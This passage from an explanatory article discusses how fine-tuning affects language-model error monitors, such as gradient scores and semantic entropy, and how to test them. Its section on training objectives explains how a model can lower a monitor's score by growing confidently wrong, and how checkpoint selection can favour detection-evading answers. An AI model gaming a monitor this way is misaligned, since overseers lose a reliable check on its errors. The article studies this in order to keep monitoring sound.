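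This is the most encouraging evidence that a warning sign can survive overfitting, although Balabanov and Linander present it as histograms and don't report an AUROC. Disagreement missed many wrong answers to science and engineering questions from outside the training domain. These answers had high entropy but low mutual information, so a monitor would need both measures. In longer answers, a monitor could do the calculation token by token, as *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) does during reinforcement learning, and so check the dose separately from the wording around it.

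The adapters all learn from the same data, however. If the typing error is in the fine-tuning set, every adapter may memorize "10 mg", and their disagreement would then disappear. Training each adapter on a different part of the data could prevent this when the error occurs once, but not when it recurs throughout the hospital's records. The adapters also inherit the original model's errors.

Running the ensemble is more demanding than storing it, because every adapter needs its own forward pass. Another option is to learn one probability distribution over adapters and sample from it. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that this method took 1.23 times as long to train as a single adapter and used almost no extra memory, whereas an ensemble needed about three times the peak memory. Each sample still requires a forward pass when the model is in use.

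*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods, including ensembles, using ten samples or adapters. On one set of common-sense questions, the methods beat ordinary fine-tuning when there was little training data, but the advantage disappeared as the training set grew. On questions about medical images with heavy noise added, ordinary fine-tuned models stayed confident in their mistakes, while most of the sampling methods became less certain. Simple temperature scaling was also competitive in that test. The Laplace approximation, which underlies curvature-weighted gradient scores, needed far more memory than the other methods.

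These comparisons measured calibration, loss and entropy, not how well each method ranks right answers above wrong ones. Temperature scaling can match an ensemble on calibration without finding the same errors. If the hospital only needs calibrated probabilities, temperature scaling takes less compute, but an ensemble may be worth running to find confident mistakes.

### Fine-tuning that keeps answers varied

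Another approach changes the training so that mistakes remain detectable. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* targets mistakes that semantic entropy misses because the model repeats them across samples. For about 12% of the wrong answers that Llama 3 8B gave on SQuAD, all ten samples were identical.

In the supervised version, each training question comes with several answers that mean the same thing in different words. A language model writes them one at a time, with access to the earlier ones, as the sampling temperature rises from 0.7 to 1.1. A language model then checks whether all the answers agree and discards the whole set if they don't. The preference version uses direct preference optimization (DPO), with a list of varied answers as the preferred response and a list of near-copies as the rejected one.

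The paper tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open. These figures are averages over the nine combinations of model and question set.

| Training | AUROC of semantic entropy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 40.5% |
| Standard SFT | 0.736 | 35.5% |
| Varied SFT | 0.749 | 38.6% |
| Varied DPO | 0.746 | 41.0% |
| Varied SFT, then DPO | 0.761 | 38.5% |

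Standard supervised fine-tuning (SFT) already improved detection, as it did for Hu and colleagues, so it is the fair baseline for SFT with varied answers. Varied SFT improved detection further in seven of the nine combinations, by 0.012 on average, and adding DPO doubled the gain. Accuracy fell after every kind of SFT, but less with varied answers, and DPO alone avoided the loss.

The paper also reports that, at a threshold that wrongly flags 20% of right answers, varied SFT cut the share of errors missed on NQ-Open from 33.7% to 19.0%. The 19.0% figure seems too low for the AUROCs the paper reports. A detector that catches 81% of errors while wrongly flagging 20% of right answers would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.80, and none of the paper's NQ-Open results is above 0.752.

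Gradient monitors might not benefit in the same way. Semantic entropy counts "5 mg" and "five milligrams" as the same answer, but a gradient computed on the model's exact words does not. Training the model to split its probability between the two phrasings would make gradients larger for right answers as well as wrong ones. The monitor would improve only if wrong answers gained more variety than right ones.

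### Combining signals

Adding a second signal helps if it catches errors that the gradient misses. Suppose each of two scores catches 60% of errors at a 10% false-alarm rate. If they succeed and fail independently, flagging an answer whenever either score is high catches 84% of errors, with a 19% false-alarm rate. If they always flag the same answers, combining them gains nothing. The 84% is an improvement only if neither score alone could catch that many errors at a 19% false-alarm rate.

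Grünefeld and colleagues found a correlation of only about −0.2 between their gradient score and the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true. The negative sign is expected, because the gradient score measures uncertainty and the model's judgment measures confidence. A weak correlation means the scores contain different information, but not that both are useful, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with the model's judgment. On TriviaQA, where the gradient score alone was near chance, combining it with the model's judgment would probably add mostly noise.

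A team should fit the weights of a combined score on labeled in-domain answers, then compare that score with the best single score on held-out answers. It has to refit the weights after fine-tuning because the relationship between gradient size and correctness can reverse from one model to another.

### Why a monitor's score makes a poor training objective

Even if large gradients indicate errors, training a model to produce small ones may not make it more accurate, because it can shrink them by becoming more confident in wrong answers. For example, if the model raises the probability it gives a wrong dose from 0.40 to 0.98, the residual size measured against its own answer falls from 1.20 to 0.04. Learning the right dose would also lower the score, but the penalty doesn't contain the information needed to learn it. In networks whose layers can be rescaled without changing the outputs, training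 could even shrink the gradient norm while leaving every answer and probability the same.

The score would then fall while the errors remained, so the monitor would no longer be useful as a check. VIGOR, Wen and colleagues' method of rewarding small gradient norms, raised accuracy, but the norms became less informative as training went on, perhaps partly because of the reward.

Even without training on the monitor's score, a team selects for answers that avoid detection if it keeps the checkpoint with the fewest alerts or removes training answers that the monitor flags. Choosing a checkpoint by the monitor's AUROC on labeled answers is safer because it takes correctness into account, but the final test then needs different questions. Diversity-oriented fine-tuning avoids the problem by training on paraphrases and never on the semantic entropy score. If a team trains on one monitor's score,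 it should keep another monitor, with a different target, out of the training.

### A before-and-after test

Whichever remedy a team chooses, it can find out whether the monitor still works by running the same test before and after fine-tuning:

1. Decide in advance what counts as failure. Duan, for example, counted an AUROC drop of 0.05 as serious and an AUROC below 0.70 as unusable, and excluded monitors that had started below 0.75.
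2. Collect three sets of questions: some from the fine-tuning set, new ones from the same domain, and some from outside it. Keep near-duplicates and questions built from the same template out of the new set if they occur in training.
3. Run the monitor on the original model and on several checkpoints, and repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds.
4. For each set, record the AUROC, the share of errors missed at the old threshold, and the share missed after resetting it on separate questions.
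5. Do the same for scores that need no gradient, such as the answer's probability and its entropy. If the monitor learns from labeled answers, add a classifier trained on hidden states with the same labels.

A well-fitted model will get nearly all of its training questions right if the training answers are right, which leaves too few errors to calculate an AUROC. A team can solve this by putting, say, 100 known false answers into the fine-tuning set of a trial model that nobody will use, then checking whether the monitor flags them.

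Fine-tuning also changes which answers are wrong. Suppose a model makes 150 hesitant errors, which the monitor separates from right answers with an AUROC of 0.90, and 50 confident ones, which it separates no better than chance. The overall AUROC is 0.80. If fine-tuning corrects 120 of the hesitant errors and the other scores stay the same, the AUROC drops to about 0.65, even though the monitor works as well as before on every remaining error. The team should therefore also calculate the AUROC on only the questions the model got right both before and after fine-tuning or wrong both times.

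Small tests can't detect small changes. With 100 wrong answers and 400 right ones, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a drop of 0.05 could be chance, although using the same questions both times reduces the noise. Adding checkpoints from the same run doesn't solve this, because they aren't independent. To deal with this, *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* calculates correlations within each run, weights all runs equally, and treats runs rather than checkpoints as the repetitions. It also removes trends over time, because two quantities that both change steadily during training will look related even if neither affects the other.

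The pattern of results then points to the cause:

| Result after fine-tuning | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| AUROC holds, but the old threshold misses more errors and a new one doesn't | The scores have only changed scale |
| AUROC falls on new in-domain questions for the monitor and for answer probability | The model has become too confident in its wrong answers |
| AUROC falls for the monitor but not for answer probability, and recovers with new references | The reference directions were outdated |
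| AUROC falls for the monitor but not for answer probability, and recovers with more precise arithmetic | Rounding had damaged the gradients |
| The monitor works on new questions but misses the planted false answers | The model has memorized errors |
| AUROC holds in the domain but falls outside it | Fine-tuning has changed how the model represents unfamiliar questions |
| The monitor never does better than answer probability, before or after | The gradient adds nothing useful |

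Several of these failures can occur together, so it helps to try the repairs one at a time, starting with fixes to the threshold, the arithmetic and the references, which don't change the model. If the AUROC on new in-domain questions is still low, the hospital needs a different source of information, such as the old checkpoint or an ensemble of adapters.
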